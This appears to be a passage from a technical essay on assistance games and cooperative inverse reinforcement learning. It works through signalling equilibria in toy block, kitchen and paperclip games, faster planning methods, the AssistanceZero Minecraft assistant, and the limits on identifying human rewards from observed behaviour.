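The speaker in the rational speech act model wants to be understood, so she would break the tie even without a noisy listener. A top block is the more informative choice for the tall shape because it fits only that shape. With α = 1, this reading raises the robot's belief in the low shape after a side block from 0.2 to 3/7, which is above the ceiling but below a half. With α = 2, the belief rises to 5/9. But the woman in the assistance game cares only about what the two of them build. If the robot finishes the tall shape either way,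 she doesn't care whether its belief in the low shape is 1/3 or 0. If the robot is noisy, she has a reason to care what it believes, because it becomes a little more likely to choose the right block whenever its belief improves.

The noise matters only when b is below 1/3. Above that, even a literal robot that made no errors would follow a side block with another side block, so a woman who wanted the tall shape would already have a good reason to start with a top block.

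### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fisac prove that the four steps produce an optimal equilibrium for the whole game, however long it lasts, if two conditions hold. They call games that meet both conditions action-separable.

- Every goal has its own actions. At least one action is best for the pedagogic human when she has that goal, and none of the best actions for one goal is also best for another.
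- Signalling costs nothing. If she takes any of these actions and the robot gives the right reply, the pair earn as much as they would have if the robot had known her goal from the start. In symbols, max over a_R of Q(a_H, a_R; θ) = V(θ), where V(θ) is the highest total available to a pair who both know θ.

The first condition implies that a perfectly rational human's action reveals her goal, so the pragmatic robot becomes certain of it. The second implies that the two then achieve V(θ). No pair of policies can achieve more, since no robot can do better than one that knew the goal from the start. The policies are therefore optimal, and because the reward is shared, they are also an equilibrium. The optimistic assumption in Q is also correct, because the robot knows θ after one action.

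Their algorithm checks whether a game qualifies:

1. For each human action, compute the literal robot's belief, its noisy reply, and what the action is worth to a pedagogic human with each goal.
2. For each goal, list the actions that are worth the most.
3. If an action appears on two lists, or prevents the pair from earning V(θ), report that the game is not separable.
4. Otherwise return the lists. The robot then looks up the human's action, reads off her goal, and helps with it.

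The running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. This product is 8 for the block game, and 200,000 for a hundred goals, a hundred human actions and twenty robot actions. This is the time for one state of the world, assuming the values of Q are already known. A long task still requires computing those values by ordinary planning, but that is far easier than planning over everything the robot might come to believe.

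The second half of the proof works for any code that passes the two checks. If two players could agree beforehand, they could just pick one. The nested reasoning is useful because it lets players find a code without agreeing first, starting from what a person working alone would do. The block game is a weak test of this, because only one code spoils neither shape. A top block spoils the low shape, so the side block has to stand for the low shape, which leaves the top block for the tall shape.

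With several free codes, the literal starting point may not select one. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Both the colour-matching code, which seems natural, and its reverse are equilibria. A human working alone would get nothing from either button, so the literal robot would learn nothing from a press and would respond to both buttons in the same way. The pedagogic human would then have no reason to prefer one button, so both would appear on both lists, and the algorithm would report that the game is not separable. The algorithm fails in Lewis's game for the same reason.

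The conditions also exclude the paperclip game and the kitchen, because in both some people have to give something up to signal.

Lazarski and Fisac call the resulting robot corrigible, meaning that the human can steer it to any goal on its list, whatever it believed at the start. This is a narrower property than leaving an off switch alone, and it doesn't let her ask for a third shape. They argue that the robot is more responsive to her actions even when its model of her is wrong. But if she is literal, it will turn half of her tall shapes into low ones.

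### How consistent the human has to be

The theorem describes a human who never makes a mistake. If β_H is finite, she sometimes does, and the robot's confidence depends on how much she gains, in its model of her, by following the code. When she wants the tall shape, she gains 2(x − y) by adding a top block instead of a side block, where x is the probability that the literal robot repeats her side block and y is the probability that it repeats her top block. In the example this gain is 0.44. The gain approaches zero if the literal robot makes almost no mistakes, because x and y both approach zero, or if it replies almost at random, because both approach a half.

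The table gives the value of β_H above which the pragmatic robot answers a side block with another side block, when b = 0.2:

| β_R of the imagined literal robot | β_H needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 545 |

Lazarski and Fisac derive the general pattern. When b is below 1/3 and β_R grows, the robot approaches certainty if β_H grows faster than exp(κβ_R), where

κ = 2(1 − 3b) / (1 + b).

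When b = 0.2, κ is 2/3. As β_R shrinks towards zero, β_H has to grow faster than 1/β_R. When b is at least 1/3, a more accurate literal robot does not require an exponentially more rational human.

The designer can choose β_R, since the literal robot is imaginary, but can't choose how consistent the human is. A β_R near 1 works well here. If β_R = 1 and the robot starts with only a 1% belief in the low shape, the gain from using a top block for the tall shape falls to 0.017, and β_H has to be about 270 before the robot will follow a side block. The theorem still covers this case, because a perfectly rational human acts on any gain. A real person would have to act reliably on a difference of less than 1% of the payoff, and that difference exists only if she imagines a robot that makes mistakes.

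The algorithm avoids the issue by treating β_H as infinite. A side block then rules out the tall shape permanently, even if she placed it by mistake. In the example, a robot that used β_H = 5 would assign the low shape a probability of 0.71. It would make the same reply, but it could still revise this estimate in a longer task.

### One action for several goals

The algorithm also needs at least as many human actions as goals. Suppose the woman might want a third shape, a straight tower, which needs two more blocks on top. If all three shapes are equally likely, then after a side block the literal robot gives the low shape a probability of 2/3 and the tall shape 1/3, so it adds another side block. After a top block, it gives the tower 2/3 and the tall shape 1/3, so it adds another top block. The woman who wants the tall shape earns 0 either way and has no reason to prefer one placement. Both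 placements therefore appear on two lists, and the algorithm stops.

The robot still learns something from her action, because a side block rules out the tower. Lazarski and Fisac call this split leverage and leave it to future work, along with a version of the algorithm that would take several steps to identify the goal. Most household tasks would probably need that version, since a person can usually want many more things than one movement can express.

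*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication (2019)* gives a more general reason why this happens. Pragmatic-pedagogic methods choose the best action for each goal separately, so different goals may get the same action. Fully recursive reasoning tends to match actions to goals jointly.

More levels of reasoning do not necessarily help either. In a separable game, they add nothing because the pair already earn as much as they could. In other games, they may not help, judging by results for language. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, show that each further level of the rational speech act model improves a trade-off between expected utility and communicative effort, but expected utility by itself can fall.

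### Whether people signal this way

Lazarski and Fisac tested their method without human participants, by calculating what the literal and pragmatic robots would believe under many combinations of priors and rationality. In an earlier experiment, reported in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), people cooked with a virtual robot, but the researchers called the experiment "very preliminary".

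Experiments with reference games offer some indirect evidence. Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, gave 254 people messages such as "red" and asked which of three objects the sender meant. In the easier puzzles, the sender could send only one message for the right object but two for its competitor. A sender who chose at random among true messages would therefore always send the observed message for the right object and send it half the time for the competitor. The literal robot uses these same likelihoods after a side block. But when the two researchers told participants in an earlier experiment that the sender was a simple computer program that worked literally, the participants treated both objects as equally likely.

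If people don't make this inference themselves, they may not expect a robot to make it. The code in the block game doesn't depend on that expectation. Suppose the woman thinks the literal robot will stay at 0.2 after a side block. With β_R = 1, she would expect it to repeat her side block with probability 0.23 and her top block with probability 0.12, so the top block would still be her better choice for the tall shape. She only has to realise that a top block can't belong to the low shape. The speakers in Sikos and colleagues' experiments did much the same when they chose a word that fits only one object.

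People also differ in how deeply they reason. In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) found that a model that let reasoning depth vary between people predicted their data better than one in which everyone reasoned alike, especially when people were interpreting messages. Mayn and Demberg found that participants who were better at logical reasoning, or at judging what others think, drew more of the inferences. A robot that assumes every human is pedagogic will therefore probably misread some of them, although people may differ less when sending messages than when interpreting them.

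The block game would make a simple experiment, because the two models of the human predict different first moves whenever she wants the tall shape. A literal human should start with a top block about half the time, and a perfectly rational pedagogic human should always do so. But with b = 0.2, an error-free literal robot finishes the tall shape whichever block she places, so participants would have no practical reason to signal. With a pragmatic robot, participants who placed a side block would get the wrong shape and could learn the code from that.

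## Solving larger games

In the block game, the robot can learn which shape the woman wants from a single placement. In most tasks, the robot needs longer to infer what the human wants. She may have to signal it over several steps, and the robot may have to act before it has understood. Lazarski and Fisac's one-round procedure does not cover such games, so the robot's designer needs a way to plan over many steps and many types.

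### One planner for two players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a problem for a single planner. They imagine a coordinator who knows only what both players know, which includes the prior, the state of the world and all past actions, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists one action for each possible value of θ. The human then takes the action listed for her own θ.

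The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent that acts over many steps without seeing the whole state. The hidden part of the state is θ, and the human's actions are evidence about θ.

Suppose the human wants one of ten equally likely dishes and has three possible actions. The coordinator's rule might prescribe the first action for dishes 1 to 4, the second for dishes 5 to 7 and the third for dishes 8 to 10. If she takes the third action, the robot assigns probability one third to each of dishes 8 to 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief, and the human's action depends only on those and θ. The robot therefore doesn't have to remember how it ruled out the other seven dishes.

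The reduction works well because θ is the only private information. In a general team problem, each player also makes private observations, and the coordinator has to track everything each of them might have seen. In an assistance game, the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of types.

The coordinator still has far too many rules to choose from. With three actions and ten dishes, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. If the robot also has three actions, the coordinator has to choose among 177,147 combinations of a rule and a robot action at every step, and an eleventh dish would triple that number.

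### Letting each type choose for itself

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a way to avoid this enumeration in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a complete plan for the robot. A plan σ consists of an action a_R to take now and a function v that gives the plan to follow after each possible human action. Let s stand for the state of the world together with θ, and let α_σ(s) be the expected total reward of following σ from s. If the human takes action a_H, the reward still to come is

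Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = Σ_s′ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) α_{v(a_H)}(s′),

where T is the probability that the next state is s′. The human knows θ and the state, so she can simply choose the action with the highest value:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max_{a_H} Q_H(s, a_H, σ).

This is a version of the Bellman update, the usual formula for working out the value of a plan backwards from its last step.

Each type can choose its action separately because σ already specifies what the robot will do after each human action, even though one type's choice can affect how the robot interprets the others. Once the plan is fixed, its expected value is the sum over types of the robot's belief in each type times what that type gets. One type's action affects only its own term, so the best rule consists of the best action for each type. With ten dishes and three actions, the planner computes 30 values instead of evaluating 59,049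 rules. It needs the robot's belief only to compare complete plans.

Because the planner compares all the robot's plans, it can also find codes that the players would miss if they only took turns improving their replies. One example is the three-message code in the paperclip game where the robot could make 70 of each item.

Malik and colleagues tested the method on a cooking game in which the human and the robot each prepare one portion of an ingredient, or nothing, at every step. They earn 1 if they complete the recipe she wants. With two ingredients, each player has three actions. The times to find the best robot policy were:

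| Possible recipes | Coordinator's combinations per step | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. Extra ingredients were harder for both methods, because they add actions as well as states. With three ingredients, the standard method did not finish within two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

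The number of robot plans still grows very fast. With three actions on each side, there are 3 plans for the last step, 3 × 3³ = 81 for the last two, and 3 × 81³, or about 1.6 million, for the last three. The planner can discard many of these along the way, but no efficient method can guarantee more than about 63% of the best payoff in every game, as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved for learners.

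For larger games, Malik and colleagues added their update to two approximate methods. One, point-based value iteration, evaluates plans at only a sample of the robot's possible beliefs. Given an hour, the standard version found no useful plan for a game with five ingredients, while the adapted version reached the maximum value of 0.9025 with five, six and seven ingredients. The other method, POMCP, samples possible futures at random. With four ingredients and four recipes, the update raised its average payoff from 0.43 to 0.63, although results varied widely between runs. The largest cooking game the researchers solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

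Another test game involved a Mars rover on a five-by-five grid with four rocks. A scientist who knows the value of each type of rock steers the rover for part of the day, and the rover collects samples on its own for the rest. Standard POMCP ran out of memory as soon as the rover could take more than one step by itself. The adapted version took up to two hours to solve the game when the scientist and the rover had two steps each, so even the faster method was far from practical for a real rover.

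### Waiting for a sandwich

Some of the simulated humans taught the robot, although nobody had programmed them to. In one cooking game, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and tomato soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. A literal human starts with a random ingredient from her recipe, so she prepares bread first with probability 1/2 if she wants a sandwich and 1/3 if she wants soup. If the robot initially assigns the two recipes equal probability and sees her prepare bread, its probability for a sandwich rises only to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

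In the solution that Malik and colleagues computed, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Somebody working alone would have no reason to wait, but the robot can infer from her waiting that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. In games with three ingredients, pairs that used the optimal solution always made the right recipe, while the literal pairs failed up to half the time.

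Malik and colleagues say that the human waits because preparing an ingredient is more likely to confuse the robot. But if she always starts soup with tomatoes, starting with bread would seem to signal a sandwich as clearly as waiting does. The planner has probably picked one of several codes that work equally well once both players know them. Someone who had never seen the solution would be more likely to start with bread. A perfectly rational human who followed this code would never start with bread, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the robot should believe if she does.

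### Humans who make mistakes

If the human sometimes makes mistakes, every action has some chance of occurring and Bayes' rule always applies. Fisac and colleagues built such a human into the planning problem a year before the faster method appeared. Their human sees the robot's current action a_R and then chooses hers with probability

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)),

where s is now only the state of the world and b is the robot's belief. The robot uses these probabilities in Bayes' rule to update its belief from b to b′. The value Q consists of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

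Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ E[Q(s′, b′, a_H′, a_R′; θ)].

These definitions are circular. The human's choice depends on Q, Q depends on the robot's next belief b′, and b′ depends on how the robot expects her to choose. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step and, at each step, look for values that are consistent with one another.

Fisac and colleagues' game with the blue and red buttons is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the right object is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and there is no discounting. If the robot expects the human to match the colours more often than not, it hands over the object that matches the button. Pressing the matching button is then worth 1 more to her than pressing the other, so she presses it with probability e^β / (1 + e^β). This is 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5, so the robot's expectation is correct. The same probabilities hold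 for the reversed code, in which each button stands for the object of the other colour, and Fisac and colleagues leave the choice between the two codes to future research.

They tried the method on a kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread, where only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In the example of the woman who waits instead of adding spinach, her actions are the same whether the robot is literal or pragmatic, so the improvement comes entirely from how the robot interprets them. With four recipes and β = 2.5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair succeeded 70% of the time and the literal pair 38%. A literal robot did about as well as the pragmatic-pedagogic pair when its human never made mistakes.

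Malik and colleagues get rid of the circularity. Since each of their plans already lists the robot's reply to every action, they can calculate the human's values without first working out the robot's belief. To allow for mistakes, they replace the maximum in their update with an average:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_{a_H} π_H(a_H | Q_H) Q_H(s, a_H, σ).

Here π_H can be the Boltzmann formula or any other rule that turns the values of her actions into probabilities. But the proof that the method finds an optimal policy assumes that she always chooses the action with the highest value, so it covers only a rational human.

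In the simulations with four recipes, the human's mistakes lowered the success rate less when she was teaching. A pedagogic human got the right meal 94% of the time if she was rational and 91% if she was Boltzmann-rational, averaged over several models the robot might have of her. For a literal human, the figures were 70% and 41%.

The pilot study with real people weakly supports the same conclusion. Twelve participants cooked with two virtual robots, one trained on the equilibrium solution and one that assumed a literal human. The robots did about equally well with two, three or four possible recipes, but the equilibrium robot did clearly better with five. Ten participants preferred it. However, each person tried the five-recipe task only once with each robot, and the researchers had told them which robot expected to be taught. Many said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One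 explained that she always picked ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

### Demonstrations that match a robot's expectations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already used an approach that needed less computation for their navigation experiment. They fixed how the robot learned and approximated only the human's best response to it.

The method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to various points on a map, with θ as the weights. Adding up the features along a path τ gives its feature counts, φ(τ). The robot uses a form of IRL that looks for weights under which a typical path would have the same feature counts as the demonstration. To teach it θ, the human should therefore show it a path whose counts are close to φ_θ, the average counts that the robot expects from someone with preference θ. But she also wants a good path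 for herself, so she chooses

τ_H = argmax_τ [ φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖² ].

The first term is the reward she collects on the way, and the second penalises any mismatch with the robot's expectations. The number η sets how much teaching matters to her.

Suppose each step near a fountain is worth 1 to her and each step near a café is worth 0.8. An expert heads for the fountain and stays there for eight steps, which earns 8. A more instructive path has four steps near the fountain and three near the café, and earns 6.4. If the robot expects someone with her preference to spend five steps near the fountain and three near the café, the squared mismatch is 18 for the expert's path and 1 for the instructive one. She gives up 1.6 in reward to take the instructive path if 17η is greater than 1.6, which means η is above about 0.094.

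The human cares about how much reward the robot will lose later because it learned the wrong weights. Computing that loss for every path would take too long, so she uses the mismatch as a stand-in.

This rule produced the instructive demonstrations that lowered the robot's regret so much in the grid experiment. The demonstrations also brought the inferred rewards closer to the true rewards, and the behaviour predicted from the inferred rewards closer to that predicted from the true ones.

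A second experiment varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise. A robot that expects random behaviour predicts the same feature counts for every θ, so it can't learn from any demonstration. If the robot expects perfect rationality, it predicts that the human will go straight to the best place and stay there. Many different preferences share the same best place, so she can't show it how she ranks the others. With moderate noise, the robot expects her to visit the second-best place fairly often too, so it can learn about that ranking from her visits there.

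### A robot that designs the test

The robot can put the human in situations where her ordinary choices are informative, instead of relying on her to choose an informative path. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a game with many episodes. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy and the human sees it. She responds with her own policy, which may be optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

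In one of their examples, the human tries to reach a target in a maze while the robot unlocks doors. The robot doesn't know where the target is, but each choice of doors creates a different maze, and the human's route through it may reveal something new about her goal. If the target is in one of eight rooms, for example, the robot could arrange the doors so that four rooms lie down one corridor and four down another. If she always chose the correct corridor, each maze would halve the possibilities, and three mazes would be enough to identify the room.

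The robot's commitment removes much of the coordination problem, because the human doesn't have to guess how it will react to her. It also removes her reason to signal, at least if she considers only the current episode, since she can't change the robot's policy until the next one. In experiments with mazes and randomly generated tasks, Kleine Büning and colleagues found that a robot choosing its policies this way estimated the reward much better than one that watched demonstrations in a single fixed environment.

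### Building houses in Minecraft

All these planners work with small sets of goals or with a few numerical weights. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person sees the plan of a house and builds it in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The assistant builds alongside her but can't see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

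No computer could store a separate probability for every possible house, so AssistanceZero uses a neural network to estimate the probability that each of ten block types belongs at each location, 11,000 probabilities in all. These are enough to calculate the expected immediate reward, because the reward adds up block by block. If a block has an estimated probability p of being right, placing it has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The assistant should place the block only when p is above a half, unless it would also learn something by placing it.

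PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did badly because of this reward. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with extra help from the researchers, it built only 7% of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues separated predicting the goal from deciding what to do. They based their method on AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Their network has four outputs:

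- how promising each of the assistant's possible actions is
- how much reward is still to come
- which block belongs at each location
- what the human is likely to do next

The assistant chooses an action by simulating possible futures, sampling the human's actions from the network's fourth output and estimating rewards from the third. Training then adjusts the network's outputs to match the results of the search, the rewards that followed, the actual house and the human's actual actions. With a simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 200 to 158. After training, it did equally well with the search switched off, so it does not need to plan at length before every move.

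Laidlaw and colleagues based the simulated human on 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses, half the time with an experienced player helping them. They compared eight models. Models trained only to maximise reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly, while those trained only to imitate people predicted well but built too slowly. The researchers chose piKL, a method that combines imitation with a search for rewarding actions. After 20 minutes, its simulated builder had completed 91% of the house on average, compared with 95% for real people.

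In the main test, 16 participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. The imitator was a fairly weak comparison because it was trained on only nine recorded sessions of a human helper.

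Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the human broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the assistant as understanding pragmatic communication, but a literal human would also remove a wrong block, because doing so is useful in itself. The behaviour shows that the assistant can generalise from a correction, which doesn't require the human to be signalling.

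AssistanceZero trains its assistant with a fixed model of the human, so it does not compute an equilibrium. The assistant learns a good response to the model, but the model never adapts to the assistant, so no new signalling code can develop between them during training. The assistant can learn to read signals only if the model already produces them, for instance because the recorded players had hinted to their human helper. In the grid experiment, by contrast, the human adapted to a fixed robot.

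Laidlaw and colleagues' formal definition also leaves out the robot's belief, which a signalling human needs to take into account. It lets her actions depend only on the state and θ, and the researchers cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. In the 2016 theorem, however, the policy also depends on the robot's belief. A woman who fetches milk as a hint should stop once the robot knows that she wants coffee, but she can't tell from the position of the milk whether it knows. In practice, the researchers used a model with a memory of past actions after finding that it predicted people better. Such a model could imitate someone who stops hinting after a while, but it would still not adjust to the assistant being trained.

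Treating the human's behaviour as fixed has the advantage that users don't have to learn a code first. A planner that controls both players can settle on a code that no real person would guess, such as one in which waiting means the human wants a sandwich. An assistant trained on recorded behaviour works with what people already do, though it may miss better codes.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear. The players would start with a much richer code than Minecraft builders have, because they could use ordinary language.

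## How exactly the robot must learn the preferences

The Minecraft assistant does not have to be sure which block belongs at a location. It should place a block as soon as the probability that the block belongs there passes a half, and learning that the probability is 0.9 instead of 0.6 would not change what it does. Similarly, Russell (2019) writes in *Human Compatible* that the robot in the paperclip game never learns the human's preference exactly but acts just as it would if it had.

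This is nearly true. A robot that knew θ would switch from 90 staples to 50 of each at θ = 4/9, where the two batches are worth the same. In the equilibrium, the robot switches at θ = 41/92, where the human starts making one of each. The gap is 1/828, with an equal gap on the paperclip side, so the robot makes the wrong batch for one type in 414. The mistake is also small, since a human with θ just below 41/92 gets 90 staples when 50 of each would have been worth only 0.11 more to her.

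The average total is 69.278 with a robot that knows θ and 69.272 in the equilibrium. About 98% of this difference comes from the human's own two items. She sometimes has to make a mixed batch to show the robot her preferences when she would rather make two of the same item. She wouldn't need to do this if the robot already knew θ.

Each of the six codes is an equilibrium, so Russell is wrong to write that the game has only one. His claim about the robot still holds. In the reversed code, where two paperclips mean "staples", the robot makes the wrong batch for one type in 396.

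### A better estimate can earn less

The robot acts on the mean of its belief, so we can measure how well it has learned θ by the mean squared error, the average squared distance between that mean and the true θ. The table compares this error with the pair's reward.

| | Mean squared error | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Robot ignores the human | 0.0833 | 51.50 |
| Expert demonstration | 0.0208 | 69.00 |
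| Equilibrium, thresholds 0.446 and 0.554 | 0.0149 | 69.27 |
| Thresholds 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.0093 | 68.11 |

The robot learns θ best in the last row, but the pair earn less there than with an expert demonstration. That code is precise about differences that don't change the best action, such as the difference between a θ of 0.3 and a θ of 0.4, which both call for 90 staples.

The navigation experiment of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues produced a similar mismatch. Teaching improved all three measures (regret, inferred rewards and predicted behaviour), but the measures did not agree closely. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when measures rise and fall together perfectly, was only 0.47. Tuning a robot to estimate rewards accurately may therefore not make it more helpful.

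### How much one action can convey

One action chosen from a set of n can lead to at most n different robot responses, however many types there are and however cleverly the robot interprets what it sees. If θ is uniform between 0 and 1, the most accurate code divides the range into n equal cells. A uniform belief over a cell of width w has variance w²/12, so the mean squared error is

1 / (12n²).

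With three actions, the mean squared error is 1/108, or about 0.0093, and the typical error (its square root) is about 0.10. Two rounds of three actions allow nine different messages, which reduces the mean squared error to 1/972, or about 0.0010, and the typical error to about 0.03. Each further round divides the typical error by three, so six rounds in total would bring it below 0.001.

The human needs more rounds to communicate preferences with more parts. In the harder version of the navigation experiment, θ consisted of ten weights. The human would need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 distinct messages just to place each weight in the right third of its range. Ten rounds with a choice of three actions in each would provide that many.

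All this assumes that she uses each round to split the remaining range of possible preferences. If she instead makes only the item she prefers, she will make two staples every time, and the robot will learn nothing new after the first batch.

### The next job

Suppose the human has made two staples, the robot has made 90, and a new order comes in. The robot can make either 90 staples or a batch of 40 paperclips and 80 staples. The mean of its belief is 41/184, or 0.223, so it values the 90 staples at 69.9 and the mixed batch at 71.1, and makes the mixed batch.

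Compared with 90 staples, that batch gives up ten staples for 40 paperclips. This is a bad exchange for anyone who values a paperclip at less than a quarter of a staple, which means a θ below 0.2. About 45% of the humans who made two staples are in that position. A human with θ below 0.2 loses 10 − 50θ, so the average loss among everyone who made two staples, compared with a robot that knew θ, is

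(92/41) × ∫₀^{0.2} (10 − 50θ) dθ = 92/41 ≈ 2.24.

For the original job, the robot only needed to know whether θ was below 4/9. Now it needs to know whether θ is below 0.2, and it has no evidence about that.

The robot can get some information about her preferences by asking. If it offers her four paperclips for one staple, she should accept when 4θ is more than 1 − θ, or when θ is above 0.2. Her answer shows whether θ is above 0.2, which is all the robot needs to know. The question is worth asking if it takes up less than 2.24 units' worth of her time and patience.

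She could also signal again by making two more items before the robot starts. In one equilibrium, she makes two staples when θ is below 11/52 (about 0.21) and one of each item when θ is between 11/52 and 41/92 (about 0.45). This recovers 2.06 of the 2.24. The rest is lost mainly because she makes mixed batches that she would not otherwise have made.

If the human and the robot had known that such orders were coming, they would have done better to use a different code from the start. The code with thresholds at 1/3 and 2/3 does 1.16 worse than the equilibrium on the original job. But the precision it wasted there is useful for later orders of this kind, saving an average of 0.56 on each, so the code is better overall from the third order onwards.

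### What her behaviour leaves open

Russell expects a robot to learn the human's actual preferences in the end, provided it gives them some probability at the start. For example, he writes that if she values paperclips at 12¢ and staples at 88¢, the robot will eventually learn these values.

That requires evidence that distinguishes her from people with other values. In the original game, experts with θ at 0.12 and at 0.3 both always make two staples. A human who makes mistakes reveals more about θ, because she makes large mistakes less often than small ones. If she is Boltzmann-rational and ignores the robot, the ratio of her two-staple batches to her two-paperclip batches approaches exp(β(2 − 4θ)). A ratio of three means that θ is about 0.23 if β is 1, but about 0.36 if β is 2, so the robot has to know how error-prone she is before it can infer θ from her errors.

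Offering her different trades would help in this game. But some reward functions lead to the same behaviour whatever options she has in a given environment, so the robot cannot tell them apart by watching her there. The reward function is then only partially identifiable.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out when this ambiguity matters. They group reward functions by the data each would produce and, separately, by the result someone wants to compute from it, such as the best policy for the robot. The ambiguity is harmless if reward functions that produce the same data always lead to the same result. In the paperclip equilibrium, this condition fails only for the one type in 414 who makes the same two items as her neighbours but would be better off if the robot made a different batch.

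One source of ambiguity is called potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state of the world, and change the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the kitchen, let the discount γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 1 when the milk is on the table and 0 when it is in the fridge. The new reward function adds 0.9 for fetching the milk, subtracts 0.1 for every step the milk stays on the table, and subtracts 1 for putting it back. These changes always cancel. If the woman fetches the milk and returns it one step later, she gains 0.9 and then loses 1, which the discount reduces to 0.9. If she never returns it, she gains 0.9 and then loses 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is also 0.9.

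So a woman who enjoys fetching milk and hates to see it sitting around behaves exactly like a woman who cares about neither. If both are Boltzmann-rational, they even make mistakes equally often.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how much about the rewards remains undetermined. They assume a person whose choices are noisy in much the same way, and a robot that knows her choice probabilities perfectly. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. Her choice probabilities give only n(k − 1) independent constraints, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n degrees of freedom remain. In a kitchen with ten states and three actions, the robot would have 20 constraints on 30 rewards, however long it watched.

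An IRL algorithm will still return a single answer, but it relies on built-in assumptions to settle what the behaviour leaves open. Cao and colleagues point out that many such methods tacitly assume the person doesn't look ahead. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same limit, that behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to a potential that depends on the state, and attributes it to the model rather than to any particular estimator. The remedies it describes are normalisations, which single out one reward function by convention.

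The woman and the robot could agree on an action that means "I hate seeing the milk out", but she has no reason to use it as long as they stay in this kitchen and share a discount factor of 0.9. Under those conditions, the robot's best policy is the same whether or not she hates seeing the milk out.

### When the kitchen changes

The ambiguity matters when something else changes, such as the discount factor. Suppose the robot has learned the version in which she enjoys fetching milk, and a designer makes it plan with a discount factor of 0.5. Fetching the milk and leaving it out is still worth 0.9 at first, but the later penalties now add up to only 0.1. The robot will fetch milk that nobody wants, because it calculates that doing so is worth 0.8 to her.

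The robot could also learn more by observing an impatient woman, who would fetch milk if she enjoyed fetching it but wouldn't bother if she didn't care. Cao and colleagues show that the robot can recover a person's rewards up to a constant if it sees her act under two different discounts or in sufficiently different environments. Designers can't adjust a person's patience, so varying the environment is more practical. She still has to spend time in each environment, and the designers have to assume that her preferences stay the same throughout.

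A changed environment can also reveal that the robot doesn't know which of two chance outcomes the human prefers. The woman's old toaster burns half the slices, and she eats whatever comes out. If golden toast is worth 2 to her and burnt toast 0, making toast is worth 1 on average. It is also worth 1 if burnt toast is worth 2 and golden toast 0, so the robot sees the same behaviour in both cases. Then she buys a toaster that burns one slice in ten. Making toast is now worth 1.8 if she prefers it golden and 0.2 if she prefers it burnt, so even a robot that has watched her for years can't tell whether she would rather have a bowl of cereal worth 0.5.

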